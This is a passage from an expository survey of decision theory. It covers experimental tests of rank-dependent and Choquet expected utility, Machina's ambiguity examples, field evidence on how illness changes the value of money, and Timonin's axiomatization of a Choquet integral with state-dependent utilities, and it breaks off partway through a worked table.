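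The exception was the kind of choice that Allais described. Two of the sets included a pair in which the safer gamble was a sure payment. Among the 22 students who saw the gambles in the usual format, these two sets produced nine strong violations. Seven were in the place and direction that Allais's example predicts, and only one was comonotonic. Rank dependence therefore helped little except where one option was certain.

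State-dependent utility cannot affect this test, because both gambles in a pair make the common payment on the same cards and the utility of that payment cancels. The result therefore supports cumulative utility no more than it supports rank-dependent utility.

Non-additive weights might matter more when people do not know the chances. Fennema and Wakker (1996), in *A Test of Rank-Dependent Utility in the Context of Ambiguity*, repeated the test with 60 students at Nijmegen and three irregular dice, which the students could examine but not throw. The students violated the sure-thing principle in 140 of 540 comonotonic comparisons (26%) and 288 of 1,080 others (27%). They also changed their choice in 28% of the pairs they saw twice, so expected utility with random mistakes fits these choices about as well as any other model.

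The layout of the gambles mattered more than rank did. Students averaged 5.3 violations out of a possible 27 when a table lined up the payments event by event, and 9.3 when the display merged events that paid the same. Fennema and Wakker acknowledge that their test can miss rank dependence, because people who cancel a visible common payment before comparing two gambles will show none, even if they weight outcomes by rank when there is nothing to cancel. In 1995 Elke Weber and Britt Kirsner produced rank dependence by drawing attention to the highest or the lowest payment.

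### Later tests of rank dependence

Many experiments have confirmed the extra weight that Allais's choices give to certainty, as Wakker (2001) reports in *Testing and Characterizing Properties of Nonadditive Measures*, and several suggest that it is stronger when the chances are unknown. The experiments mostly find a weighting curve that is steep at both ends and flat in the middle, rather than the convex curve that theorists usually assume. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, a 10% chance of the best outcome has a weight of 0.19, a 10% chance of the worst has 0.29, and the 80% in between has only 0.53.

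In 2020 Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested the effect of rank more directly. Suppose a gamble pays X with chance 0.4, Y with chance 0.3 and Z with chance 0.3, and Z is always the lowest payment. The experimenter raises Y a little and asks how far Z can fall before the person prefers the original gamble. When X drops from above Y to below it, Y moves from the middle rank to the top. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the weight of Y rises from 0.16 to 0.32 while the weight of Z stays the same, so the person should accept a loss on Z about twice as large. Bernheim and Sprenger found almost no change in the loss people accepted. Wakker criticised their tests in 2023.

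Random error in choices can also make expected utility look worse than it is. For example, people might choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second pair divides both chances by four, so under expected utility the gap in value also shrinks to a quarter. If each valuation contains random error of the same size, choices in the second pair will be closer to 50–50, and the shares choosing the safer option will differ between the pairs even if everyone maximises expected utility. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) identifies this bias in the usual test, which compares the two shares, and recommends testing only whether people prefer the same option in both pairs. The card gambles of 1994 avoid the problem because changing a common payment leaves the gap in expected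 utility unchanged.

### Machina's examples

Mark Machina, who had derived subjective probability without expected utility together with Schmeidler, turned Ellsberg's method against the Choquet model. Machina (2009), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms*, traced the difficulty to the separability between events that the model keeps from expected utility. In one example an urn holds 50 balls that are red or yellow and 51 that are black or green, both in unknown proportions. With the payments that Aerts, Geriente and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Ambiguity and Machina Preferences Within a Quantum-theoretic Framework for Decision-making*, used when they tested it, the acts are:

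| Act | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 202 | 202 | 101 | 101 |
| f₂ | 202 | 101 | 202 | 101 |
| f₃ | 303 | 202 | 101 | 0 |
| f₄ | 303 | 101 | 202 | 0 |

Under f₁ the chance of receiving 202 is exactly 50/101. Under f₂ it is unknown, but dividing each group of balls evenly between its two colours gives a slightly higher estimate of 50.5/101. A person who dislikes unknown chances may well choose f₁ despite this difference. Under f₃ and f₄ almost everything depends on unknown chances, so the same person may choose f₄ for its slightly better estimated chances.

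Choquet expected utility forbids this combination. The layer of utility from 101 to 202 rests on "red or yellow" under f₁ and f₃, and on "red or black" under f₂ and f₄. Every other layer is the same for both acts in a pair, so

CEU(f₁) − CEU(f₂) = CEU(f₃) − CEU(f₄) = [ν(R∪Y) − ν(R∪B)] × [u(202) − u(101)].

Cumulative utility makes the same prediction. Write D(A) for W(202,A) − W(101,A). Then

CU(f₁) − CU(f₂) = D(R∪Y) − D(R∪B),

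CU(f₃) − CU(f₄) = D(R∪Y) − D(R∪B).

Letting the value of money vary with the event through W therefore does not fix the model. In both theories, the preference between two acts cannot depend on payments they share at the top or bottom of the ranking, a property Machina calls tail-separability. Green and Jullien's ordinal independence is the same idea for known probabilities.

The second example, the reflection example, relies on symmetry. An urn holds ten balls that are red or yellow and ten that are black or green:

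| Act | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| g₂ | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| g₃ | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| g₄ | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |

Exchanging red with green and yellow with black turns g₁ into g₄ and g₂ into g₃. The person knows as much about one group of balls as about the other, so anyone who prefers g₁ to g₂ should also prefer g₄ to g₃. A strict preference is quite natural, because all the unknown chances in g₁ concern one group of balls, while those in g₂ are spread over both. Under CEU, however, g₁ beats g₂ only if ν(Y) exceeds ν(B), and then g₃ also beats g₄. A CEU maximiser who respects the symmetry must therefore be indifferent in both pairs.

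L'Haridon and Placido (2010), in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, found that more than 70% of their sample violated tail-separability. According to *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* (2016), 68 of 94 students (72%) did so in the version above. That is well above one half, which is the right benchmark because people who are indifferent and pick at random will reverse about half the time.

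Aerts and colleagues gave 200 colleagues and friends a questionnaire that did not let them express indifference. On Ellsberg's three-colour urn, 125 of them made the two usual choices. On the urn with 101 balls, 59 chose f₁ and f₄, as Machina expected, 17 chose f₂ and f₃, and the other 124 made choices consistent with CEU. If the reversals were only mistakes, the two kinds should be about equally common, but the first was clearly more common.

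In the reflection example, 123 of the 200 (62%) reversed, as did 130 (65%) in a version with higher shared payments. Aerts and colleagues concluded that these results do not confirm L'Haridon and Placido's, because the group as a whole had no clear preference between g₃ and g₄. But the prediction concerns each person's pair of choices, and both reversal rates are again higher than indifference would produce. The results for this example are still evidence against CEU, though weaker than those from 2010.

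### Replies to Machina

Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido showed in 2011 that the examples are equally troublesome for the main models that use a set of probabilities, including maxmin expected utility and several of its relatives. Marciano Siniscalchi discussed the reflection example in a short 2008 note, *Machina’s Reflection Example and VEU Preferences*. His model, vector expected utility, takes expected utility under one baseline probability and adjusts it for the act's exposure to each source of uncertainty. If utility equals money, g₁ varies by 50 between red and yellow and not at all between black and green, while g₂ varies by 25 within each pair. The adjustment can differ between g₁ and g₂ and still be the same for g₁ and g₄ and for g₂ and g₃, as symmetry requires.

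Dillenberger and Segal (2015), in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples*, showed that Segal's 1987 model accommodates all of Machina's examples. In that model, a person treats the unknown contents of the urn as a first lottery and the draw of the ball as a second. The person evaluates both by a rule such as rank-dependent utility, without multiplying the probabilities together.

For example, suppose that each group of ten balls is all of one colour, with an even chance of either. Let utility equal money, and let chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 have weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.55. If the first group is all red, g₁ offers an even chance of 25 or 0, worth 0.4 × 25 = 10. If it is all yellow, g₁ offers an even chance of 50 or 25, worth 35. Overall, g₁ is an even chance of 35 or 10, worth 20. For g₂, the four equally likely urns are worth 35, 25, 20 and 10, so g₂ is worth 10 + 0.55 × 10 + 0.4 ×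 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 19.5. A person with these weights strictly prefers g₁ to g₂ and, by symmetry, g₄ to g₃.

Machina added further examples in 2014. In one, an urn holds a red ball and two balls that are each black or white. One act pays 100 on red, c on black and 0 on white. The other pays 0 on red, c on black and 100 on white. The person choosing is indifferent between c and an even chance of 100 or 0. If the utility of 100 is 1 and the utility of 0 is 0, the expected utility of either act lies between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on the mix of black and white balls, so the leading models imply indifference. *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment* reports an experiment whose subjects were not indifferent. The comment adds that this need not count against the models' treatment of unknown chances. Someone who has ordinary probabilities but violates expected utility can also strictly prefer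 one act, because such a person may not treat c and the even-chance lottery as interchangeable within a larger gamble.

### Does one capacity serve at every level?

If a person's capacity is the same however well off they are, and they give an event a weight of 0.4 where a known chance would have 0.5, they always lose 0.1 in utility for each unit staked on it. Baillon and Placido tested this kind of constancy in 2019. According to Ozbek's summary, they rejected it and found substantial evidence that people become less averse to unknown chances as they become better off overall. Ozbek's model, in which the capacity depends on the worth of the act, can describe this pattern.

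Other experiments vary the size of the prize. If people follow expected utility when the chances are known, CEU implies that the known chance of winning a prize they consider as good as a bet on an event for that prize does not depend on the prize's size. Bouchouicha and colleagues reported in 2017 that attitudes to ambiguity change with the stakes. Cumulative utility permits this because each prize has its own capacity. This flexibility does not help with Machina's urns, but it may be useful here.

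A third line of work concerns Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom for mixtures with a constant act, which CEU also implies. In 2023 König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann tested it together with a weaker version, which says only that preferences do not change when one constant act replaces another in the mixture. Ozbek cites their experiment as evidence that attitudes vary where the leading models hold them fixed. He warns that the experimental results may not all have the same cause, and that some experiments do not separate a person's overall level from other things that change with it.

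### How much do the richer models gain?

A counterexample does not show how badly a theory does in ordinary choices. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ever since Ellsberg*, using data from a portfolio experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In each of many rounds, 154 people divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid only in its own state. They knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between states 1 and 3.

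Ellsberg's pattern can appear here through prices. Suppose the asset for state 1 is the cheapest, but the person buys more of the asset for state 2. If the person assigns a single probability to each state, this makes sense only if state 1 has a probability below 1/3. If the person also buys more of the asset for state 2 when the asset for state 3 is the cheapest, state 3 must have a probability below 1/3 too. The probabilities of states 1 and 3 must add up to 2/3, so no single set of probabilities can explain both choices.

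Almost nobody fits any theory perfectly over many choices, so Dembo and colleagues gave each person a score for each theory. A score of 0.9 means that the choices fit the theory once one allows the person to have wasted 10% of each budget. The shares of people with scores above 0.9 were:

| Theory | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility | 28.6% |
| A rule with a kink where the assets for states 1 and 3 pay the same | 39.6% |
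| One probability for the states, but not necessarily expected utility | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the last two fits the person better | 50.0% |
| Any rule that respects the known chances and treats states 1 and 3 alike | 68.2% |

The kinked rule is a special case of both CEU and maxmin expected utility, and its kink is the kind that keeps Dow and Werlang's investor from trading. It fitted better than the rule with one probability for 42.9% of the people, and worse for 44.8%. On average, the best-fitting parameter corresponded to only a mild dislike of unknown chances. Using the better of the two rules for each person instead of subjective expected utility saves, on average, 3.8% of the budget that the person would otherwise appear to have wasted.

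In a matching experiment where every state had a known chance of 1/3, people's choices were about as close to expected utility as they were here, but the alternatives added little. That agrees with Schmeidler's idea that non-additive weights apply when chances are unknown. Still, close to half of the people were better described by a single probability.

### What illness does to the value of money

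Choices among acts do not separate the value of money in illness from the probability of illness, so field estimates of state-dependent utility need another source of information. In 1990 Kip Viscusi and William Evans used a survey in which chemical workers imagined that a different chemical would replace the ones they handled, rated the risk of the changed job, and stated how much more pay they would want. The ratings supply the missing probabilities, and comparing jobs with different risks is a choice between chances of injury, like the choices Drèze used. Viscusi and Evans concluded that an injury lowers both utility and the marginal utility of money. Their estimate assumes that the workers answered sincerely about both risk and pay.

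In a 2013 study, Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo used reported happiness instead of choices. They followed older Americans in a long-running survey and asked whether illness reduces happiness more for people with high permanent income than for those with low. If it does, extra money must add less to happiness in illness than in health. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a person's number of chronic diseases lowers the marginal utility of consumption by 10% to 25%.

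A fall of this size reduces how much insurance people want. At fair prices, the insurance customer who valued money half as much in illness as in health wanted only a quarter as much of it when ill. If the factor were between 0.9 and 0.75 instead of one half, the customer would want between 81% and 56% as much money in illness as in health, even after insurance had paid the medical bills. The method does not use probabilities, but it assumes that reported happiness tracks utility in the same way for rich and poor when their health changes.

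Economists who use spending data take the observed frequency of illness as a measure of people's beliefs, and assume that people plan their spending to maximise expected utility. Using this approach, Lee Lillard and Yoram Weiss concluded in 1997 that illness raises the marginal utility of consumption for retired Americans. In 2024, Richard Blundell, Margherita Borella, Jeanne Commault and Mariacristina De Nardi studied how the spending of Americans over 65 responds to temporary changes in health and income, and concluded that bad health lowers marginal utility. The direction of the effect may well depend on the illness, since a person who needs help at home can use money that a person confined to bed cannot.

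The laboratory experiments pay money on cards, dice and coloured balls, whose outcomes give people no reason to value money differently from one state to another. The field studies allow the value of money to vary by state but assume additive probabilities, so they can mistake one departure from subjective expected utility for the other. The same insurance customer, for example, chooses exactly as someone would who values money equally in both states but weights known chances of 0.8 and 0.2 as 8/9 and 1/9. An economist who uses the frequency of illness as the weight will conclude that this second person values money less when ill. Bets on a roulette wheel would distinguish the two people.

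## One capacity with a separate utility for each state, 2015 to 2016

A person may weight illness by its rank and also value money differently when ill. Cumulative utility allows both, but it merges weight and utility into one function W(x,A), and choices do not show how much of W is weight. Timonin (2015), in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, kept the two apart. In this model a person has one capacity ν and a separate utility function for each state. With the states "well" and "ill", the act (x, y), which pays x if well and y if ill, has the value

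- ν(well)u_well(x) + (1 − ν(well))u_ill(y) when u_well(x) ≥ u_ill(y);
- (1 − ν(ill))u_well(x) + ν(ill)u_ill(y) when u_well(x) ≤ u_ill(y).

This is the Choquet integral of the two utilities. The weights depend on the state in which the person is better off, which may not be the state that pays more money.

Timonin took the problem from multicriteria decision analysis, the study of choices between options with several attributes. Someone choosing a car, for example, compares top speed, colour and comfort. Analysts often model such choices with a Choquet integral because attributes can reinforce or duplicate one another. But the integral ranks its terms, so it seems to require that a colour be better or worse than a top speed. The same difficulty arises with states of the world if a payoff of 40 need not be as good when ill as when well.

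### Insuring utility instead of money

Let ν(well) = 0.3 and ν(ill) = 0.4, with u_well(x) = x and u_ill(y) = y/2 + 30. Extra money is worth half as much in illness, but a sick person with no money is as well off as a healthy one with 30, perhaps because a hospital provides a bed and meals. The act (60, 40) has utility 60 if well and 50 if ill, so its value is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53. A sure 40 has utility 40 if well and 50 if ill, so the person is better off ill, and the value is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 44.

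The two states are equally good when x = y/2 + 30, for example at (30, 0), (50, 40), (60, 60) and (80, 100). On one side of this line the person is better off well, and on the other side better off ill:

- when better off well, the person values an act at 0.3x + 0.35y + 21, and would give up at most 6/7 of a unit if ill for one more unit if well;
- when better off ill, the person values it at 0.6x + 0.2y + 12, and would give up as much as 3 units if ill for one more unit if well.

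The rate jumps on the line, so if one unit of money payable if well costs r times as much as one unit payable if ill, the person buys an act on the line for every r between 6/7 and 3. A person with the same capacity who values money equally in both states buys equal payments for every r between 3/7 and 3/2. The first person's limits are twice as high because money is worth half as much to them when ill as when well.

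At r = 1, someone who starts with 70 if well and 20 if ill gives up 20 if well to get 20 more if ill, ending with 50 and 40. The value rises from 49 to 50. Full cover would give 45 in both states and a value of 48, which is worse than no insurance. A richer person with the same preferences, who starts with 100 if well and 36 if ill, ends with about 65 if well and 71 if ill, so they want slightly more than full cover. Only someone whose two amounts add up to exactly 120 chooses full cover at this price.

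In this model, the unpleasantness of an illness also affects choices. Suppose the illness becomes more painful, which lowers u_ill by 20 however much money the person has. Under state-dependent SEU this changes no choice, because it subtracts the same amount from the value of every act. In this model it moves the line to x = y/2 + 10. The person with 90 to divide now takes about 37 if well and 53 if ill, instead of 50 and 40, although money adds no more utility in illness than before. A pessimist who evens out utility will pay to make a bad state less bad even when money does little good there. Someone who insures only against expenses would not, so changes in pain without changes in cost would be a good test.

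With two states, any rule of this kind with a convex capacity is still maxmin expected utility, but with a separate utility for each state.

### Finding the border from choices

Earlier derivations of Choquet expected utility begin with constant acts and comonotonic acts, but neither notion helps when each state has its own utility. A constant act can be good in one state and bad in the other, and if the two states have different kinds of outcome, such as holidays if well and hospital rooms if ill, there are no constant acts. Timonin therefore had to describe the two regions without saying in advance where they meet.

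The description uses a condition called triple cancellation, which holds whenever the value of an act is a sum of one term for each state. The person in the example violates it:

| Act | Alternative | Values |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 12) | (64, 0) | 40.2 and 40.2 |
| (50, 36) | (64, 24) | 48.6 and 48.6 |
| (40, 12) | (54, 0) | 37.2 and 37.2 |
| (40, 36) | (54, 24) | 43.2 and 45.6 |

In the top two rows, a gain from 50 to 64 if well makes up for a fall from 12 to 0 if ill and also for a fall from 36 to 24, so the two losses are equally large. In the third row, a gain from 40 to 54 if well makes up for the fall from 12 to 0. It should then make up for the fall from 36 to 24 as well, but in the last row the person strictly prefers (54, 24) to (40, 36). Of the eight acts, only (40, 36) leaves the person better off ill than well, so the other weights apply only to that act.

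Timonin's main axiom allows such violations but limits where they can occur. Each act z defines two sets of acts. Acts in the first set are at least as good as z if the person is well and no better than z if the person is ill. Acts in the second are at least as good as z if the person is ill and no better if the person is well. Triple cancellation must hold on at least one of these sets. For z = (60, 40) it holds on the first set, because the person is better off well than ill under every act in it. For z = (40, 40) it fails on the first set, which contains all eight acts in the table, but holds on the second. For z = (50, 40) it holds on both. Where tradeoffs are not additive everywhere, the acts z for which triple cancellation holds on both sets form the border between the regions, so an observer can find the border from choices without asking in which state the person is better off.

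Three further axioms tie the regions together.

- Steps that are equal in one region are equal in the other. When the person is better off well, the steps from 40 to 54 and from 54 to 68 if well each make up for losing 12 if ill. When the person is better off ill, each makes up for losing 42. The sizes of the compensating losses differ, but the steps remain equal to each other.
- The comparison of steps carries over from one state to the other through indifference. The person finds (50, 0) as good as (30, 30), and (70, 0) as good as (30, 60). The steps from 30 to 50 and from 50 to 70 if well are equal, so the matching steps from 0 to 30 and from 30 to 60 if ill must also be equal when the observer measures them directly.
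- If a state matters somewhere in a region, it matters throughout that region.

Köbberling and Wakker's tradeoff consistency covered both of the first two conditions, but Timonin's version does not compare the same sum of money across states. It therefore allows for a person whose utility is √x in health and logarithmic in illness, and for the person who needs a treatment costing 20.

The remaining axioms are mostly familiar: completeness and transitivity, a ranking of outcomes within each state that never strictly reverses, both states mattering somewhere, solvability, and finite standard sequences. Timonin also assumes that the outcomes are dense, so that whenever one act is better than another, some act lies between them, and that the border has no gaps. If all these conditions hold, the person ranks acts by the Choquet integral for some capacity ν and utilities u_well and u_ill. Conversely,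 anyone who ranks acts this way satisfies the main axiom and the three that tie the regions together.

### How the jump fixes the scale

With additive weights, choices fix only the products p(s)u_s(x). A jump in the exchange rate supplies the missing information. On the border both sets of weights apply, and they must give an act the same value. In the example,

0.3u_well + 0.7u_ill = 0.6u_well + 0.4u_ill,

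which is possible only if u_well = u_ill. The general proof is the same: either the weights do not change at the border, in which case the tradeoffs are additive everywhere, or the utilities are equal there.

An observer who knows none of the numbers in the example can recover them all from choices. Suppose the observer has found that each extra unit of money is worth the same within a state, and that the exchange rate between the states jumps along the line through (30, 0) and (50, 40). Choices follow 6x + 7y on the side of the line where health is better and 3x + y on the other side. The two states are equally good under both of these acts, so the observer can give (30, 0) utility 0 in each state and (50, 40) utility 1 in each state. Going from the first act to the second adds 20 if well and 40 if ill.

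- Under 6x + 7y, health contributes 120 and illness 280 to the increase. Their shares are 0.3 and 0.7, so ν(well) = 0.3.
- Under 3x + y, health contributes 60 and illness 40. Their shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so ν(ill) = 0.4.

If choices followed 6x + 7y everywhere, there would be no jump and no reason to prefer one pair of reference acts to another. Using (0, 0) and (70, 60) instead of the acts above would give shares of 1/2 and 1/2. An observer has the same problem with anyone whose weights are additive.

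Baccelli's argument about pessimists relied on the same switch between two sets of weights. Timonin adds axioms that identify when preferences have this form, and shows that choices also determine the origins of the utilities. Adding a constant to u_ill alone changes choices, as in the example of the painful illness.

How much choices reveal depends on the capacity. The theorem distinguishes these cases for two states:

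| ν(well) and ν(ill) | What choices fix |
|---|---|
| Both strictly between 0 and 1, with a sum other than 1 | The capacity, and both utilities up to one common scale and one common origin |
| One equal to 0 or 1, the other strictly between | The capacity, and the same common scale and origin for outcomes that can appear where both states count; for the rest, only the order |
| Both 0 or both 1 | The capacity, and the order of outcomes within and between states |
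| Strictly between 0 and 1, with a sum of 1 | Only the additive contribution of each state |

In the second row, suppose ν(well) = 1 and ν(ill) = 0.4, and no payment exceeds 100. Utility in illness then never exceeds 80. A payment above 80 if well alone determines the value of the act, so above that level choices show that more is better but not by how much. In the third row, weights of 0 describe a person who looks only at the worse state. This person's choices reveal that 50 if well is as good as 40 if ill, but not the size of any difference in utility.

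The 2015 paper stated that the capacity is unique in every case, including the additive one. Timonin's 2016 doctoral thesis at Queen Mary University of London, *Axiomatizations of the Choquet integral on general decision spaces*, corrected this. When tradeoffs are additive everywhere, the weights are arbitrary, as in ordinary state-dependent SEU, and even a non-additive capacity can fit. If the observer adds a large enough constant to u_ill, illness always has the higher utility, so ν(well) never enters the calculation and can take a wide range of values.

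Like Savage's probability, Timonin's capacity is unique only among representations of one kind, in this case Choquet integrals. The method assumes that a person's weights switch where the two states are equally good, rather than, for example, at a customary standard of living. A reference point of 50 if well and 40 if ill would also produce kinks, but they would follow the lines x = 50 and y = 40, as in cumulative prospect theory. A kink along the sloping line from (30, 0) to (60, 60) is much harder to explain with a reference point.

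It is less clear what it means for 50 if well to be "as good as" 40 if ill, when nobody ever chooses between the two. Timonin concedes that such statements are "not easy to grasp". One comparison is with a project manager who gives workers different tasks but can still say who is ahead, because each worker's milestones correspond to the project's. Timonin (2018), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, also points to psychologists' experiments in which people match a light's brightness to a sound's loudness. One could check the inferred scale against Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical lotteries over state and prize. Someone whose choices bend at (50, 40) should be indifferent, if asked, between being well with 50 and being ill with 40. Agreement would support both methods, since one relies on choices and the other on sincere answers.

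### Equal utility or equal money

Cumulative utility orders the states by payment. Its exchange rate can therefore jump where the payments are equal, but tradeoffs must be additive among all acts that pay more if well. Timonin's person is well off enough when ill to violate this requirement. All eight acts in the table above pay more if well than if ill, so under cumulative utility the three indifferences imply a fourth, between (40, 36) and (54, 24). A strict preference between those two acts rules out cumulative utility for any function W.

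Around the constant act (40, 40), the person in the example requires 3 more units if ill for giving up one if well, and would give up 3 units if ill for one more if well, so the rate does not jump there. A person with the same capacity and linear utility in both states, who satisfies cumulative utility, has rates of 3/2 and 3/7 on the two sides of (40, 40), and no jump at (50, 40). If an experimenter held the payment in illness at 40 and raised the payment in health from 30 to 60, the rate would therefore fall at 50 for the first person and at 40 for the second. Since W need not be smooth, a single fall at 50 could also come from a bend in W(x,well). Repeating the measurement with a payment of 20 in illness distinguishes the two explanations, because a bend in W(x,well) stays at 50, whereas the jump in Timonin's model moves to 40.

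This experiment needs states that matter to the person, as health does, so coloured balls would not work. When the states do matter, the experimenter cannot easily vary the payments over a wide range. Timonin's papers contain no such experiment.

Cumulative utility in turn allows choices that Timonin's model excludes. Take the earlier example with W(x,well) = 0.5√x, W(x,ill) = 0.01x and W(x,both) = √x. When the person receives more if well than if ill, raising the payment if well from 0 to 25 and then from 25 to 100 adds 2.5 each time. When the person receives more if ill, the same increases in the payment if well add 4.75 and 4.25. The axiom on steps forbids steps that are equal in one case and unequal in the other. This person's weights depend on the size of the stake, and one capacity with two utilities cannot describe the person's choices.

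Neither model therefore contains the other, although both include Choquet expected utility and state-dependent SEU. Unlike Chew and Wakker, Timonin compares steps at different ranks, and so obtains separate weights and utilities whenever the weights are not additive.

### More than two states

The extension to many states needed a new axiom and a different proof, although the 2015 paper had predicted that it would be mostly technical. Timonin (2016), in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets*, applies the main condition to each pair of states while holding the outcomes in all other states fixed. This yields comparisons such as "better off in state 1 than in state 2". With three states, these comparisons could form a cycle, with state 1 better than 2, 2 better than 3, and 3 better than 1. No utilities can produce such a cycle, so the new axiom excludes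 it.

More states can also limit what choices reveal, because the jumps may link only some of the states. Two states interact if, at some act, the tradeoffs between them are not additive. Timonin calls a group of states linked by a chain of interactions an interaction clique. Choices determine a common scale and origin within each clique, but they do not connect the scales of different cliques.

Ellsberg's urn shows how this works. Any Choquet integral is a weighted sum in which each event A contributes a coefficient m(A) times the lowest utility on A. For the urn capacity, in which red has weight 1/3 and black and yellow have 1/6 each, the sum is

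1/3 u(red) + 1/6 u(black) + 1/6 u(yellow) + 1/3 min(u(black), u(yellow)),

where u(red) is the utility of the outcome if the ball is red, and so on. The act that pays 90 on black, 60 on red and 30 on yellow has the value 20 + 15 + 5 + 10 = 50, as before. Only black and yellow appear together in a minimum, so they form one clique and red forms another.

The person may now have a separate utility for each colour. The jump where black and yellow are equally good ties their scales together, but red has no such jump with either. An observer can therefore double the utility on red and halve its coefficient to 1/6 without changing the choices. The coefficients then add up to 5/6, and dividing by this sum gives red a weight of 1/5, black 1/5 and "black or yellow" 4/5. The preference for betting on red, first explained by black's lower weight, can now be explained by equal weights on red and black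 and a prize that is worth twice as much if the ball is red.

This does not undermine the usual reading of Ellsberg's experiment, because nobody has a reason to value money more when a red ball is drawn. It does mean that a dislike of unknown chances is not always enough for identification, since that dislike must link the relevant states. If the chances of illnesses are unknown and the chance of an accident is known, a patient's choices might reveal how the value of money in one illness compares with its value in another, but not with its value after the accident.

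For each clique, the theorem also needs at least two acts that make the person equally well off in all of the clique's states. Without them, the least attractive outcome in one state may be better than the best outcome in another. The two states then never switch rank, so preferences cannot determine the weights uniquely. Timonin regarded the requirement as a simplifying assumption and was still trying to remove it.

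### Why comonotonic axioms exclude the model

A lemma in Timonin's 2018 paper shows that if all states have the same set of possible outcomes and the border between any two states always falls where their outcomes are equal, then u_1(x) = u_2(x) for every outcome x, so one utility function serves for all states. This is because the states are then equally good whenever their outcomes are equal. An axiom that places the borders at equal outcomes, as the axioms for comonotonic acts do, therefore imposes state-independence when combined with Timonin's other conditions, even if state-independence is not assumed explicitly.

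The step from a border to equal utilities works only for states that interact. If the two states contribute 0.5√x and 0.01y, tradeoffs are additive everywhere, including among comonotonic acts, yet no single utility fits both states. The lemma is also consistent with Chew and Wakker's rule, which places the border at equal money but lets the value of money vary with the event. Their rule lacks the axiom that steps equal in one region are equal in the other, and it has no separate utilities to compare.

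The lemma explains why one cannot make Choquet expected utility state-dependent just by adding a state subscript to u and keeping Schmeidler's axioms. Timonin claims to be the first to derive separate utilities for the states from preferences among acts alone. Drèze had done something similar for people who can influence which event occurs. Timonin's derivation does not require such influence, but it does require weights that change with rank.

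### Where the method fails

Mr. Smith's wife may die in an operation. For most people in his position, no sum of money after her death would make life as good as having her alive and winning nothing. If this is true of Mr. Smith, he is better off if she lives, whichever act he chooses. His weights then never switch, his tradeoffs are additive, and the observer can again offset any change in his weights with a change in his utilities. The method works for states that money can make equally good, such as a mild illness, but it does not reveal his beliefs if money cannot come close to compensating him.

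The same failure can come from narrow data. Suppose an insurer sees only policies that leave people with at least 90 if well and at most 100 if ill. For the person in the example, utility is then at least 90 in health and at most 80 in illness, and every observed choice follows 6x + 7y. More records of the same kind would not help. The insurer would need data on customers whom insurance left better off ill than well, and insurers try hard to avoid such cases.

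The theory also requires exact kinks, which real choices may not have. If a person's weights shift gradually as the difference between the states grows, there is a band of acts around which tradeoffs are not additive on either side, and the main axiom fails. In the portfolio experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, a rule with a kink was the better description for fewer than half of the people, so for many there may be no border.

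The size of the jump matters too. For a person with ν(well) = 0.3 and ν(ill) = 0.4, the exchange rate changes from 3 to 6/7, which would be easy to notice. For a second person with the same utilities but ν(well) = 0.44 and ν(ill) = 0.54, it changes only from about 1.70 to 1.57. The theorem applies equally to both, since neither pair of weights adds up to 1, but an experimenter whose subjects often make mistakes could probably identify only the first.

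Small errors in the answers can also cause larger errors in the weights. Suppose an observer knows the rates on both sides of the border and uses two indifferences to locate it. If (50, 0) is as good as (30, 30), the indifference curve through them must bend at (36, 12). If (70, 0) is as good as (30, 60), the curve through those acts must bend at (42, 24). From these two bends, the observer correctly calculates ν(well) = 0.3 and ν(ill) = 0.4. But if the person instead judges (50, 0) to be as good as (30, 33), the first bend moves to (37.4, 10.8), and the observer calculates ν(well) = 0.23 and ν(ill) = 0.49. The sum of the weights hardly changes, so the observer still gets the overall degree of caution about right, but misjudges how it divides between the states.

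The theorem avoids such problems by assuming that outcomes are dense and that the observer knows the person's whole ranking. Timonin thinks that most of the structural assumptions are only technical and could be dropped with a longer proof. With finitely many choices, the observer has to estimate the utilities and the capacity together. If the utilities are known, each observed choice is a linear restriction on the weights, and a computer can fit them efficiently. If both are unknown, every restriction multiplies weights by utilities, and the search may stop at a solution that is far from the best. Timonin reviewed the few attempts that existed, which used approximate methods and small examples. The number of weights also grows quickly, from 2 with two states to 1,022 with ten.

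Most applied work avoids the difficulty by assuming the common scale. Timonin's example is a 2012 study by Li and colleagues, who fitted a Choquet integral to hotel reviews. They assumed that a given number of stars was equally good on every criterion and that each extra star added the same value. The fitted weights are unique only because of these assumptions. Similarly, an economist who fits a capacity to insurance choices gets a unique result only by assuming the same utility for money in sickness and in health.

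## A common utility scale across states, 1987 to 2026

A model that combines a separate utility function for each state with rank-dependent weights requires knowing in which state the person is better off, whereas subjective expected utility does not. For example, a person may have utilities u_well(x) = x/100 and u_ill(y) = √y/10 for sums of money from 0 to 100, and think the two states equally likely. If an observer doubles u_ill and changes the probabilities to 2/3 for well and 1/3 for ill, the subjective expected utility of every act rises by a third, so no choice changes.

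Now let the weights come from a capacity with ν(well) = 0.3 and ν(ill) = 0.4. As before, (x, y) pays x if well and y if ill.

| Act | Utilities if well and if ill | Value | Utilities after doubling u_ill | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 16) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 |
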